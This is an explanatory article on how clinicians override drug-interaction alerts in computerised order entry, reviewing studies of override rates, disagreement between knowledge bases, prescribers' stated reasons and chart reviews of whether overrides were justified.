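# Drug-interaction alert overrides in clinical decision support

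## How a drug-interaction alert is triggered and answered

A drug-interaction alert warns a clinician that two drugs ordered for the same patient may do harm in combination. Clinicians enter prescriptions and other orders through computerised order entry, and clinical decision support gives them advice, reminders or warnings about the particular patient. A clinician who gets an interaction alert can change the order or go ahead with it, and usually goes ahead. In *Drug Safety Alerting in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs (2009) reviewed the published studies of drug safety alerts and found that clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of them. Because the software logs both the alerts and the responses, hospitals have an unusually full record of what professionals do when a rule interrupts their work and they have to make a decision.

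Computerized order entry goes back to El Camino Hospital in Mountain View, California. Engineers from the aerospace company Lockheed began work on the system in 1965, and the hospital fully accepted it in 1974, according to IEEE Milestones' *Pioneering Medical Informatics, 1965-1974*. The best-known early evidence that order entry made prescribing safer came from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention* (Bates, Leape and colleagues, 1998) compared the same wards before and after the switch to order entry. Serious medication errors that nobody caught in time fell by 55%, from 10.7 to 4.86 per 1,000 patient-days. Preventable harm fell by only 17%, which could easily be chance. A 1999 study that van der Sijs cites found an 86% drop in such errors, but only after four and a half years of measuring mistakes and adjusting the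 software. Neither figure isolates the effect of interaction alerts, since van der Sijs credits legible orders as well as decision support.

### One order, from entry to outcome

A patient who has taken warfarin for years develops a urinary infection, and a physician orders trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, a common antibiotic. Warfarin is an anticoagulant that prevents clots by interfering with vitamin K, which the body needs to make clotting factors. The review *Warfarin and Antibiotics* (2023) gives two probable reasons why the combination is dangerous. The antibiotic disrupts the gut bacteria that produce vitamin K, and it inhibits CYP2C9, a liver enzyme that breaks warfarin down. Both effects slow clotting. In one study that the review describes, of long-term warfarin users aged 65 or older, the odds of a hospital admission for bleeding were 2.7 times as high with this antibiotic (95% confidence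 interval 1.46 to 5.05). A warning about this interaction is therefore reasonable.

When the physician selects the antibiotic, the software pairs it with each drug on the patient's medication list and looks up each pair in the knowledge base, a list of drug pairs and their severity ratings. If the patient is already on eight drugs, it does eight lookups. The entry for warfarin and the antibiotic has a severity rating, usually with a few lines on the mechanism and some advice. If the rating reaches the minimum the hospital has set, an alert window opens on the screen.

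That window is an interruptive alert, which the physician has to answer before continuing. A non-interruptive alert, such as a line of text near the order, does not require a response. An interruptive alert is a soft stop if the prescriber can dismiss it alone, sometimes after giving a reason, and a hard stop if it blocks the order. Some hospitals have tried nearly hard stops, which let the order through only by a narrow exception, such as a call to the pharmacy.

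With a soft stop, the physician can cancel or change the order, which counts as accepting the alert, or go ahead, which counts as an override. The physician might accept by switching to amoxicillin, which has no significant known interaction with warfarin. Override counts include both careless decisions and sound ones, such as when a physician who knows the infection resists amoxicillin lowers the warfarin dose for a week and books an extra clotting test.

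The order then goes to the pharmacy, where a pharmacist checks it and may see a second alert for the same pair from the pharmacy's own software. A pharmacist who is worried can phone the physician. In the Netherlands, the pharmacy check is older than the prescriber alert. Van der Sijs describes how Dutch hospital pharmacists used to type handwritten orders into a system with safety alerts, often after the patient had already taken the drug. Showing alerts to the prescriber fixed this delay but also meant that the prescriber was interrupted.

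If the order stands, the patient takes both drugs. Many patients will not be harmed, but some will bleed. Harm caused by a drug is called an adverse drug event.

### Who writes the rules

Most US hospitals buy their knowledge base from a company. Widely used products include Micromedex, Lexicomp and Medi-Span, and each rates interactions on its own scale. Lexicomp's interaction checker has five levels, which Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, burden, and associated factors of severe potential drug–drug interactions*, list as A (no known interaction), B (no action needed), C (monitor the treatment), D (consider changing it) and X (avoid the combination). Micromedex has major, moderate and minor levels. According to *Burden and Determinants of Drug–Drug Interactions at Hospital Discharge* (2025), "major" covers interactions that may threaten life or may need medical intervention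 to prevent serious effects. The Netherlands instead has a single national database of doses and interactions, the G-standard, which feeds every pharmacy and order-entry system in the country, inside and outside hospitals.

The commercial lists differ considerably, even though their editors can all read the same pharmacology. In *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy*, Shareef, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) ran the prescriptions of 130 outpatients on anticoagulants, at a public hospital in the United Arab Emirates, through Micromedex, Lexicomp and the free site Drugs.com. Together, the three flagged 1,143 different drug pairs. All three flagged only 107 of those pairs, about 9%, while 799 were flagged by just one.

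Severity ratings varied even among the 107 shared pairs. All three databases gave the same rating to 39 of them, 29 as moderate and 10 as major. Micromedex rated 65 of the 107 as major, Drugs.com 24 and Lexicomp 17. The anticoagulant apixaban with the painkiller diclofenac was major in Micromedex, moderate in Drugs.com and minor in Lexicomp. The overall agreement on severity came to a kappa of 0.16, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. The advice attached to the ratings varied too, as a few of the shared pairs show:

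| Drug pair | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban and aspirin | Major, monitor | Major, monitor | Major, monitor |
| Amiodarone (heart rhythm) and clopidogrel (prevents clots) | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Moderate, monitor |
| Atorvastatin (cholesterol) and dabigatran (anticoagulant) | Major, avoid | Minor, no action | Minor, no action |
| Spironolactone and valsartan (both for blood pressure) | Moderate, monitor | Major, monitor | Major, monitor closely |

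Some of this spread may be an artefact, because Shareef and colleagues had to translate three vocabularies into one scale, and they warn that poorly matched terms would show up as disagreement. But translation cannot explain why most pairs appeared in only one database. The problem also extends beyond anticoagulants. For the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, *Deciphering the Intricate Interplay in the Framework of Antibiotic-Drug Interactions* (2024) checked the 169 interactions that Drugs.com lists as major against Medscape, another online checker. Medscape rated 58 of them as moderate and did not report another 55; a further 20 involved compounds that it does not index. Neither comparison checked the ratings against patient outcomes, so neither gives a reason to prefer one database to another, but they show that whether a physician sees an alert depends partly on which product the hospital bought.

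Whether an alert appears also depends on how the hospital configures the knowledge base. Vendors let their customers set the minimum severity for an alert and the minimum strength of evidence behind it, and a committee of physicians and pharmacists often makes these choices. In *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product*, Co, Strasberg and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of these choices with a safety test in which a hospital's prescribers enter risky orders for 10 to 14 invented patients and record which warnings appear. Medi-Span with every alert switched on caught all of the drug-interaction orders. Hospitals that used Medi-Span in 2018 caught 78% on average, with individual hospitals ranging from 0 to 100%. The brand of record system explained almost none of the variation in overall scores. In one group of 16 hospitals that shared both a record system and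 a knowledge base, overall scores on the 2024 test ranged from 26% to 89%.

Two of the five authors work for the company that sells Medi-Span, and they ran the fully enabled product through only one version of the test. Neither fact affects the finding that scores vary between hospitals. The meaning of that variation is less clear, because the test gives hospitals credit for warning about dangerous orders but deducts nothing for needless warnings on safe ones. A low score may reflect neglect, or a committee's decision to switch off alerts that its physicians had stopped reading.

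Hospitals can also prevent an order without an alert. Co and colleagues describe some hospitals that have removed from their ordering menus the option to give vincristine, a cancer drug, by spinal injection, which is deadly. Prescribers there can order it only for injection into a vein, so there is no alert to override.

### Why a rule for a drug pair fires so often

Commercial interaction rules are mostly simple lookups on the ingredients. Chou, Boyce and colleagues (2021) point out in *Designing and evaluating contextualized drug–drug interaction algorithms* that these rules ignore dose, route, timing and the patient's risk factors. Some rules cover a broad therapeutic class rather than specific ingredients. For the warfarin patient, such a rule triggers the same alert whether the antibiotic course lasts three days or thirty, and whether last week's clotting test was normal or alarming.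 It triggers the alert again even if the patient took the same two drugs last winter without trouble. Van der Sijs's review found high override rates when physicians renewed a prescription, as one would expect if the patient had already tolerated the combination.

Dose is the most obvious factor that alerts omit. In a study summarised by Chou and colleagues, more than half of the alerts about statins, the common cholesterol drugs, were judged inappropriate because the software had ignored the patient's dose. For *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (2025), German pharmacists reviewed 647 alerts, nearly all of them high-severity, and found that 17% had inappropriate content. In 28 cases, the alert warned of dangerously high potassium levels even though one of the two drugs contained only a trace of potassium, as some laxatives do.

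Using more of the patient's record could remove many unneeded alerts, but the gain varies widely by interaction. Chou and colleagues chose eight interactions, each with alerts that physicians at an Arizona hospital had overridden more than a thousand times in three months. Drug experts then wrote a decision tree for each interaction, using data already in the record, such as dose, age, diagnoses and potassium level. On three months of past records, rules that check only for the drug pair would have produced 3,020 alerts. The trees classed 1,584 of these (52%) as needing no special precautions. That included all 282 alerts for fluconazole (an antifungal) with opioids, but only 4 of the 468 for warfarin with antidepressants. The experts' tree put 368 of the remaining warfarin alerts under "avoid combination". Physicians override these warfarin alerts in large numbers, though specialists with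 the patient's data would keep most of them. The 52% can't be generalized to a whole knowledge base, because the team picked interactions that looked likely to benefit. Nobody has tested whether the trees reduce harm.

The gap looks wider still when experts judge every alert a patient generates. In *Identification of Medication Prescription Errors and Factors of Clinical Relevance*, Russmann, Martinelli and colleagues (2023) screened the prescriptions of 314 inpatients at two Swiss hospitals with commercial software, and clinical pharmacologists reviewed the results against each patient's record. The software produced 15.5 alerts per patient, counting warnings about food, age and dose as well as interactions, while the experts made 0.8 recommendations per patient. About 70% of the experts' decisions turned on a factor that a pair rule does not check, such as another illness or a laboratory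 value. One of the two programs used gave about three interaction alerts per patient and the other gave 26, although the experts found similar numbers of real problems on the wards concerned. These comparisons rely on the judgment of one small team. Another team might have intervened more often, but would be unlikely to do so twenty times as often.

Pair rules survive for practical reasons. A rule that depends on kidney function needs a working link to the laboratory system, and one of the Swiss programs had its kidney check disabled because it had no such link. Few studies show which patients a given interaction harms, so the experts who write finer rules often have little evidence to use. Hospitals rarely control the vendor's logic. Chou and colleagues write that vendors know customers complain of too many alerts but worry about leaving out one that mattered. That worry is understandable,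 because a missing alert can be traced to the company after a patient is hurt, whereas each needless alert takes a few seconds of a physician's time.

Besides taking seconds to answer, alerts can cause alert fatigue, which is reduced attention to alerts, including important ones, after exposure to too many or to irrelevant ones. In 2003, when van der Sijs was leading the order-entry project at the Erasmus medical centre in Rotterdam, physicians began to complain of useless alerts and admitted that they often dismissed them unread. A needless warning about a laxative can make a physician less attentive to a later one about warfarin. However, physicians may miss alerts that are less intrusive. Chou and colleagues mention a randomised trial of well-targeted potassium alerts that hardly changed what physicians did, perhaps because all the alerts were non-interruptive and physicians did not notice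 them.

Whichever database they use and however they display alerts, all of these systems detect possible conflicts with fixed rules written without knowledge of the individual patient. A person who knows the patient then decides whether to go ahead.

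## Outpatient prescribing in Massachusetts and two other states: nine in ten alerts overridden

Outpatient clinicians override about nine in ten drug-interaction alerts. Much of the evidence comes from a group of Boston researchers working with the internist Saul Weingart. They first studied a few primary care practices, then analyzed records from a commercial prescribing product, and then tried to estimate how much harm the accepted alerts had prevented.

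### Five practices in Boston

*Physicians' decisions to override computerized drug alerts in primary care* (Weingart, Toth and colleagues, 2003) covers 3,481 consecutive alerts from five adult primary care practices that shared an order-entry system. Physicians overrode 91.2% of the drug-allergy alerts and 89.4% of the high-severity interaction alerts. The team then reviewed the charts for a random sample of 189 alerts and found that physicians had prescribed the drug in 122 cases and had not in the other 67.

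Renewals made the biggest difference, with odds of an override 17.74 times as high as for new prescriptions (95% confidence interval 5.60 to 56.18). For example, if physicians overrode 80% of alerts on new prescriptions (odds of 4 to 1), they would override nearly 99% of alerts on renewals (71 to 1). The interval is wide, but even its lower end would give an override rate of about 96% for renewals. Doctors still in training were less likely to override alerts (odds ratio 0.26).

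Physician reviewers judged 69 of the 189 sampled alerts (36.5%) inappropriate. The sample overrepresented alerts that physicians had heeded, which made up over a third of it but fewer than one in ten alerts in daily practice. If heeded alerts were more often appropriate than overridden ones, then more than 36.5% of alerts in daily practice were inappropriate.

Weingart and colleagues concluded that the threshold for alerting was too low, partly because they found only three adverse drug events among the 122 overridden alerts and none among the 67 heeded ones. These numbers are too small to show whether overriding is safe. If overriding made no difference to harm, all three events would still fall in the overridden group about 27% of the time by chance, and the P value in the study was 0.55. Three events in 122 are consistent with a true rate of harm anywhere from about 0.5% to 7%. If one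 heeded alert in a hundred were followed by harm, a sample of 67 would still contain no events about half the time. The team would have needed more than 1,800 charts in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall in the rate of harm from 2.5% to 1.25%.

Reviewing more charts would not have made the groups comparable, though, because the physicians chose which alerts to heed. Patients who never received the drug could not suffer its interaction, so a count near zero was likely in that group. Many of those who did receive it were renewing a combination they had already tolerated. Neither group shows what would have happened to patients if their physicians had heeded the alerts they overrode. Chart review also misses any harm that nobody recorded.

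### From 3.5 million prescriptions to 21,000 changed orders

In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, Isaac, Weissman and colleagues (2009) analysed 233,537 alerts from 2,872 clinicians in Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania from January to September 2006. The clinicians all used PocketScript, a prescribing product that took its alerts from Cerner Multum, a commercial knowledge base.

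According to the Harvard Gazette's *Clinicians override most medication safety alerts*, these clinicians submitted 3.5 million electronic prescriptions, and about one in 15 produced an alert. A few thousand of the alerts concerned allergies, and the rest were interaction alerts. In *Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of 34 studies, Villa Zapata, Subbian and colleagues (2022) report that clinicians overrode 208,534 of the 229,663 interaction alerts. They accepted the other 21,129, or 9.2%, so interaction checking changed about 0.6% of all prescriptions.

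The vendor's severity ratings barely affected what clinicians did. The alert counts below come from O'Reilly's *Doctors override most e-Rx safety alerts* (2009), and the last column shows those counts multiplied by the acceptance rates that Isaac and colleagues found.

| Severity rating | Alerts shown | Accepted | Orders changed or cancelled (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 143,943 | 10.4% | 15,000 |
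| Moderate | 67,973 | 7.3% | 5,000 |
| Low | 17,747 | 7.1% | 1,300 |
| All interaction alerts | 229,663 | 9.2% | 21,100 |

Nearly two thirds of the interaction alerts had the highest severity rating. If clinicians had accepted these only as often as low-severity alerts, they would have changed about 4,750 fewer orders out of almost 144,000. Isaac told Hagland (2011) in *One-on-One with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center Researcher Thomas Isaac, M.D.* that he had expected a bigger difference.

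Even among high-severity alerts, acceptance ranged from 2.2% to 43.1% depending on the two drug classes. Isaac gave Hagland the example of steroids with antirheumatic drugs, which doctors often prescribe together for rheumatoid arthritis. Both can suppress the immune system, so the risk is real, but rheumatologists almost certainly know about it and override the alert nearly every time. Clinicians were also much less likely to accept an interaction alert if the patient had received the drug before (odds ratio 0.03). If they accepted 20% of alerts about drugs new to the patient, that ratio would imply under 1% for drugs the patient had already had. The Boston practices showed the same renewal effect, but this sample was nearly seventy times as large.

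Irrelevant alerts seem a likelier cause of the overrides here than the number of alerts. Clinicians received an average of 81 alerts each over nine months, or about two a week, whereas Russmann and colleagues counted 15.5 per patient in Swiss hospitals. The average may hide a few very busy prescribers. Isaac told Hagland that physicians who wrote more prescriptions also overrode more, which could reflect alert fatigue or greater knowledge. Weingart also pointed to irrelevance, telling O'Reilly that the results did not show physicians recklessly ignoring warnings, because too many of the warnings did not fit the patient.

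The group recommended re-rating alerts that clinicians often override, letting clinicians silence alerts for drugs a patient has already received, and customising alerts by specialty. Their data support the second recommendation well but the third less well, since acceptance did not differ significantly between specialties (P = 0.16). That test pooled all alerts, so specialists might still differ over particular drug pairs.

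### How many alerts it takes to prevent one harm

In an early 2009 interview with O'Reilly, Weingart wondered how many of the few accepted alerts had improved care. "Is the juice worth the squeeze?" he asked. Later that year, *An empirical model to estimate the potential impact of medication safety alerts* (Weingart, Simchowitz, Padolsky and colleagues, 2009) offered an estimate based on 279,476 alerted prescriptions that 2,321 Massachusetts clinicians wrote in the first half of 2006. Drug Store News' *Fewer e-prescribing alerts could save lives* (2009) identifies the product as PocketScript, so these were probably many of the same clinicians that Isaac and colleagues had studied. The 91% override rate in both papers is therefore close to a single finding.

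For each of 100 common interaction alerts, four physicians and three pharmacists estimated how likely the combination was to cause an adverse drug event, how severe the event would be, and what care the patient would need. Based on these estimates, the alerts that clinicians accepted probably prevented 402 events, 49 of them potentially serious. The team estimated that these alerts prevented three deaths and saved $402,619, or about $173 per clinician.

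The number of alerts per prevented event depends on which alerts are counted. Dividing the 279,476 alerted prescriptions by the 402 prevented events gives 695, but Weingart and colleagues reported 331. Their figure matches the result of dividing the 133,051 interaction alerts that Villa Zapata and colleagues list for the same paper by 402. According to Drug Store News, the model excluded redundant, allergy and insurance-formulary alerts, which probably accounts for the gap. The larger total is certainly a broader count of some kind, because it exceeds what Isaac and colleagues found in three states over a longer period.

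| Alerts shown for each… | Using 133,051 interaction alerts | Using 279,476 alerted prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| adverse drug event prevented (402) | 331 | 695 |
| potentially serious event prevented (49) | 2,715 | 5,704 |

The right-hand column is arguably the better measure of the burden on clinicians, who had to deal with the redundant alerts too, while the left-hand column better measures the usefulness of interaction checking itself. The uncertainty in the estimates matters more than the choice of column. The interquartile range for events prevented was 133 to 846, which gives a range of 157 to 1,000 for the first figure in the table.

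The 402 events are a modeled estimate, and nobody observed any of them. The model assumes that the panel's probabilities are about right and that the 100 common alerts represent the rest. Counting an event as prevented by the software also assumes that the clinician would have gone ahead without the alert, that no pharmacist would have caught the problem, and that the replacement drug did no harm. These three assumptions push the estimate up. The model also leaves out harm that clinicians prevented by overriding an alert and then watching the patient more closely, which pushes the estimate down.

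The 402 averted events came from about 11,900 accepted alerts, so the panel in effect judged that about 3.4% of accepted alerts averted harm. That rate is believable, but it is close to the 2.5% rate of harm that the Boston chart review found after overrides, and neither figure is reliable enough to show that clinicians were accepting the right alerts.

At ten seconds an alert, 331 alerts take 55 minutes of prescribers' time, which most people would accept for one less injured patient. Alert fatigue would be the larger problem. In the model, a tenth of the alerts accounted for 60% of the prevented events and 78% of the savings. If that means a tenth of the alerts shown, clinicians saw about 55 of these high-value alerts for each event those alerts prevented, compared with roughly 745 for the rest. Weingart and colleagues therefore advised vendors to suppress the low-value alerts.

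Better evidence on harm has been slow to arrive. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a systematic review covering 1990 through 2024, included only eight controlled studies and describes the effect of interaction software on patient outcomes as unproven.

### The rate in other studies

Outside the PocketScript data, override rates vary a good deal. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, combined the published studies and found a pooled override rate of 79.8% (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. They submitted the paper to *JMIR Human Factors* in November 2025, but as far as searches by title and author show, it is still a preprint, so the pooled rate could change before publication.

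*Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024), another meta-analysis, this one published in a journal, pooled 16 studies and put the rate at 90% (85% to 95%). Its I² was 100%, meaning that all the variation between studies reflects real differences between them rather than chance, so the average does not describe any particular clinic. The two meta-analyses probably differ mostly because they included different studies.

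Villa Zapata and colleagues give the numbers of both alerts and overrides for 29 studies. The average override rate is 81% if each study counts equally and 90% if each alert does, because one American study of ten sites supplied 3.1 million of the 4.0 million alerts. The first figure is a better guide to a typical research site, while the second is closer to what happens to a typical alert, although it mostly describes those ten sites.

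The lowest override rate in the range is uncertain. Villa Zapata and colleagues list two Massachusetts papers that each cover 24,849 alerts from two sites over 36 months, evidently the same alerts. One paper has 14,966 overrides (60%) and the other 13,766 (55%). The difference is exactly 1,200, which looks like a copying error. The lower count gives 55.4%, the same figure that O'Sullivan and colleagues report as their minimum. Even the higher rate is far below the 91% among other Massachusetts outpatient clinicians who used PocketScript, so the gap has more to do with which alerts the software showed, and how, than with careless doctors in one state.

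### What a log counts as an override

Some of the variation in override rates comes from which interactions a summary counts, not from how clinicians behave. Most summaries give a rate of 89.4% for Weingart's first study, which covers only high-severity interactions. Villa Zapata and colleagues give 95% for the same study because they count interactions of every severity.

Repeat alerts have a larger effect. If ten patients' new prescriptions each trigger an interaction alert and physicians change three of the orders, the override rate is 70%. Over the following year, the other seven patients each renew three times, and physicians override the same alert every time. The log now holds 31 alerts and 28 overrides, although no clinical decision has changed. A study that counts every alert would report a rate of 90%, while one that counts each patient and drug pair once would still report 70%.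 Given how strongly renewals predicted overrides in both Boston-led studies, this effect must account for some of the nine in ten.

A log also records only the physician's immediate response to an alert. A physician might cancel an order on seeing the alert, check the patient's chart, and enter the same order an hour later, overriding the alert when it reappeared. The software would count one acceptance and one override, though the patient received the drug. A physician might also override the alert and later stop the other drug, which removes the danger but leaves the override in the count. Villa Zapata and colleagues warn that studies may define overrides differently, and that finding out what the prescriber intended takes more data than a count of clicks.

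Out-of-date medication lists cause another kind of override, since the sensible response to an alert about a drug the patient no longer takes is to override it. Weingart, Simchowitz, Shiman and colleagues (2009) surveyed 300 Massachusetts clinicians who used a commercial prescribing system, and 184 replied. Of those, 58% named such alerts as a problem.

The same survey found that many clinicians act on alerts without changing the prescription. In the previous month, 49% had counselled a patient about possible reactions because of an alert, 44% had looked something up, and 33% had changed how they monitored a patient. Altogether, 63% had done something other than stop or modify the order. These figures rely on recall and count clinicians who did so at least once, so they don't show the share of alerts that led to such actions. A log would record each of these cases as an override.

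Drug-interaction alerts often recommend monitoring, as they do for every interaction that Lexicomp rates level C. The software logs an override even when a physician follows this advice by keeping the order and booking a blood test.

Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, counted 7,098 interaction alerts among inpatients at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, in 2020. Physicians overrode 6,551 of them, or 92%. They gave the reason "will monitor as recommended" for 33% of the overrides and "will adjust the dose as recommended" for 27.1%. If they did what they said, they heeded the alert in 60% of overrides. Excluding those cases would leave about 2,600 alerts that physicians did not act on, lowering the rate from 92% to 37%. The true figure surely lies somewhere in between, since some physicians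 may not have followed through. Only a reviewer with the patient's chart can tell whether they did and whether the override was justified.

### Reasons typed into a box

Many systems ask for a reason before they allow an override, partly so that the pharmacist checking the order can see why the prescriber overrode the alert. Grizzle, Mahmood and colleagues (2007), in *Reasons Provided by Prescribers When Overriding Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts*, tested whether this works at six US Department of Veterans Affairs medical centres. They collected 291,890 overrides, mostly from the year to June 2004. The department classes interactions as "critical" or "significant", and prescribers had to type a reason, in free text, to override an alert for a critical one. Two team members rated each reason, counting it as useful if it showed that the prescriber knew of the interaction and had taken steps to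 limit the harm.

For critical interactions, 53% of the mandatory reasons were blank. Grizzle and colleagues suggest that the software accepted the space bar or enter key as an answer. Raters found 43% of the remaining reasons useful, or 20% of all critical overrides. With about 210,000 critical overrides in the data, pharmacists received roughly 42,000 useful explanations and 111,000 blank ones.

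The most common explanations that prescribers wrote included "patient has been taking combination" and "patient being monitored". The raters counted the first as useful only if the prescriber added that the patient had tolerated the drugs, because otherwise a pharmacist would have to phone to find out. This standard is strict, but counting every such answer as useful would have raised the total only slightly.

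Prescribers who left the reason box empty were not necessarily careless. Grizzle and colleagues point out that everyone treating a patient in this system could read the full record, so some prescribers may have seen no need to explain. Others may have thought of the alert as an aid to themselves rather than a message to the pharmacy. The software also prompted for a reason only once per prescribing session and attached it to every interaction it had flagged, so some recorded reasons belonged to a different pair of drugs. The team could not calculate an override rate because it had no data on orders that prescribers abandoned after an alert.

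Grizzle and colleagues thought that drop-down menus might help, and later systems adopted them, but it is hard to know how reliable the answers are. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, a study of primary care overrides with coded reasons, prescribers chose "will monitor as recommended" for 43.9% of 496 overrides, "will adjust dose as recommended" for 16.9% and "patient has already tolerated combination" for 15.7%. They chose "other" for 19.7%, and wrote an explanation in fewer than a fifth of those cases. The first two reasons add up to 61%, almost the same as in Medina. Physicians on two continents may manage interactions in the same way, or two similar menus may offer the same easy way to dismiss an alert. O'Sullivan and colleagues conclude that answers such as "will monitor" provide little insight into alert fatigue.

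### Nobody agrees on how to measure alert fatigue

High override rates are the usual evidence for alert fatigue, but few researchers have defined the term. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for definitions in systematic reviews, assuming that reviews would have needed one. Only one of the 22 reviews they included gave a measurable definition, which used the number of alerts as a proxy. The others reported measures such as alert counts (12 of the 22 reviews), override rates (10) and acceptance rates (10) without explaining what level would indicate fatigue.

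Ray and colleagues argue that alert fatigue should make prescribers override all kinds of alerts at similarly high rates, because they have stopped paying attention to any of them. If override rates differ by type, prescribers may instead be misjudging certain warnings, or the warnings may be badly designed. In that case, a hospital that cuts alerts to reduce fatigue could remove warnings its physicians need.

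In Isaac's data, clinicians accepted alerts at nearly the same rate across severity ratings, as one would expect if they clicked without reading. But acceptance varied twentyfold between drug classes, which could hardly have happened unless they were reading at least the drug names. The simplest explanation is that they looked at the drugs and ignored the rating. Fatigue may partly explain this, but the override rate does not distinguish it from sound judgment about common combinations.

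Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall in the rate of *appropriate* responses from an established baseline, after allowing for other influences. They present this as a hypothesis for others to test. This is better than counting overrides, because correctly overriding a pointless alert would no longer count as evidence of fatigue. Newton and colleagues (2026) would add clinicians' own reports of fatigue to the objective measures.

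The proposal would be hard to carry out. A hospital that has shown alerts for fifteen years has no baseline from before its physicians grew tired of them, unless it studies new recruits or a new kind of alert. It also needs someone to judge whether each response was right for that patient. Only three of the 22 reviews reported such judgments.

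## Chart reviews in Boston: how many overrides were justified

Researchers who judge overrides by chart review usually start by drawing a sample from the log. A few physicians and pharmacists write criteria for when overriding each kind of alert is justified, test them on some cases and revise them until the group agrees. Reviewers then read the sampled charts and mark each override as appropriate or inappropriate, and another clinician settles any disagreements.

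When a patient on warfarin needs an antibiotic, the criteria might accept an override if the physician ordered a clotting test within three weeks. A reviewer checking the record may not see a test done at a clinic outside the hospital's network, and so may judge a sound override unjustified.

Most published reviews of this kind come from one group at Brigham and Women's Hospital. The group includes David Bates, who led the 1998 study of order entry there.

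### Four outcomes behind one override rate

An override rate measures how often clinicians kept their orders after an alert, but not how often the alert was relevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* (Park, Chae and colleagues, 2022) examined both for 382 alerts in a Seoul emergency department. The table compares its counts with those of two invented clinics, each with 100 alerts.

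| Alert relevant to the patient? | Order | Outcome | Seoul | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Changed | Successful alert | 13 | 10 | 10 |
| Yes | Kept | Neglected warning | 15 | 0 | 70 |
| No | Kept | Justified override | 340 | 90 | 20 |
| No | Changed | Needless change | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Both invented clinics have an override rate of 90%, so their click logs would look the same. But physicians in Clinic A heeded every relevant alert, while those in Clinic B ignored seven out of eight.

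The Seoul physicians overrode 92.9% of the alerts, and the reviewers approved of 92.4% of their responses. The table leaves out six cases that the reviewers could not decide. But nearly all of the approved responses were overrides of irrelevant alerts. Only 28 alerts were relevant, and the physicians overrode 15 of them, more than half.

These proportions do not apply to interaction alerts, which Park and colleagues left out. The researchers also chose 20 alerts because physicians often overrode them, and the alerts were non-interruptive.

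Their charts do show that a log can overstate acceptance. The log recorded 200 of the sampled alerts as overridden and 182 as not overridden. The reviewers found that physicians had often reissued the same prescription within 48 hours, and they counted those cases as overrides. They counted 355 overrides in total, so at least 155 of the 182 apparent acceptances (85%) were overrides.

### What reviewers found in 36 primary care practices

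*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* covers interaction alerts at 36 practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, from 2009 to 2011. Prescribers there received 24,849 interruptive alerts and accepted 40% of them, a high share that probably owes something to a committee that had spent years removing unhelpful rules. They overrode the other 14,966. (The lower count of 13,766 that Villa Zapata and colleagues list for the same alerts is therefore probably the copying error.)

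The team examined 496 overrides and classed 338 (68.2%) as appropriate. That figure depends more on the drugs than on the patients. A physician and a pharmacist first screened the drug pairs using several knowledge bases, and classed an override as inappropriate if the combination carried any of a list of serious risks. A pharmacist then read the charts for the 338 overrides that had passed. If a physician had added a low dose of sildenafil for a patient already stable on the prostate drug tamsulosin, the reviewers would apparently have classed the override as inappropriate at the screening stage.

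Among the 158 inappropriate overrides, the most common risk was a sharp fall in blood pressure (45 cases), the danger of combining sildenafil with tamsulosin. Another 34 risked serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of serotonin activity in the nervous system, 7 risked seizures, and 9 risked both. In 26 cases the risk was harm to the heart, including fatal rhythms, and in 13 it was priapism, a prolonged erection that can cause lasting damage. The remaining 24 included combinations that could cause infection or make a drug less effective. Only one override failed the screening because of bleeding risk, so at least 13 of the 14 overrides (out of 496) that involved warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole or a related antibiotic must have passed.

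The pharmacist who read the charts checked whether the prescribers' stated reasons held up:

| Reason the prescriber chose | Overrides checked | Chart bore it out |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | 63 (80.8%) |
| Other, with no explanation | 80 | 70 (87.5%) |

Prescribers who said they would monitor the patient did so about a third of the time, while most of those who gave no explanation had a plausible reason in the notes. The comparison is a little unfair because monitoring counted only if a test was ordered within a set period, such as three days for methotrexate or three weeks for warfarin, whereas any potential reason in the notes was enough when the explanation was blank. Still, a pharmacist who sees "will monitor" should not assume that the patient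 will be monitored.

At the hospital in Medina, physicians chose "will monitor" or "will adjust the dose" for 60% of their overrides. If they followed through as often as the Boston prescribers, they monitored the patient or adjusted the dose in only about 28% of overrides. They would then have ignored about 66% of all alerts, rather than the 37% they would have ignored if they had always followed through.

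In Boston, senior staff physicians were the least likely to carry out the intended action. They did so in 67 of 143 cases (47%), compared with 49 of 59 (83%) for nurses and 33 of 34 for medical assistants, although the sample included only five assistants. Overall, prescribers followed through on 214 of the 338 overrides that had passed the screening. The share of appropriate overrides is 68% if only the drug pair has to be defensible, and 43% (214 of 496) if the prescriber must also have followed through.

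### From 496 overrides to 14,966

Reviewers found 158 of 496 overrides (31.9%) inappropriate. If the same rate applied to all 14,966 overrides, about 4,770 would have been inappropriate over three years. That is nearly 1,600 a year, or one for every five alerts shown. Adding the overrides without follow-up would bring the three-year total to about 8,500.

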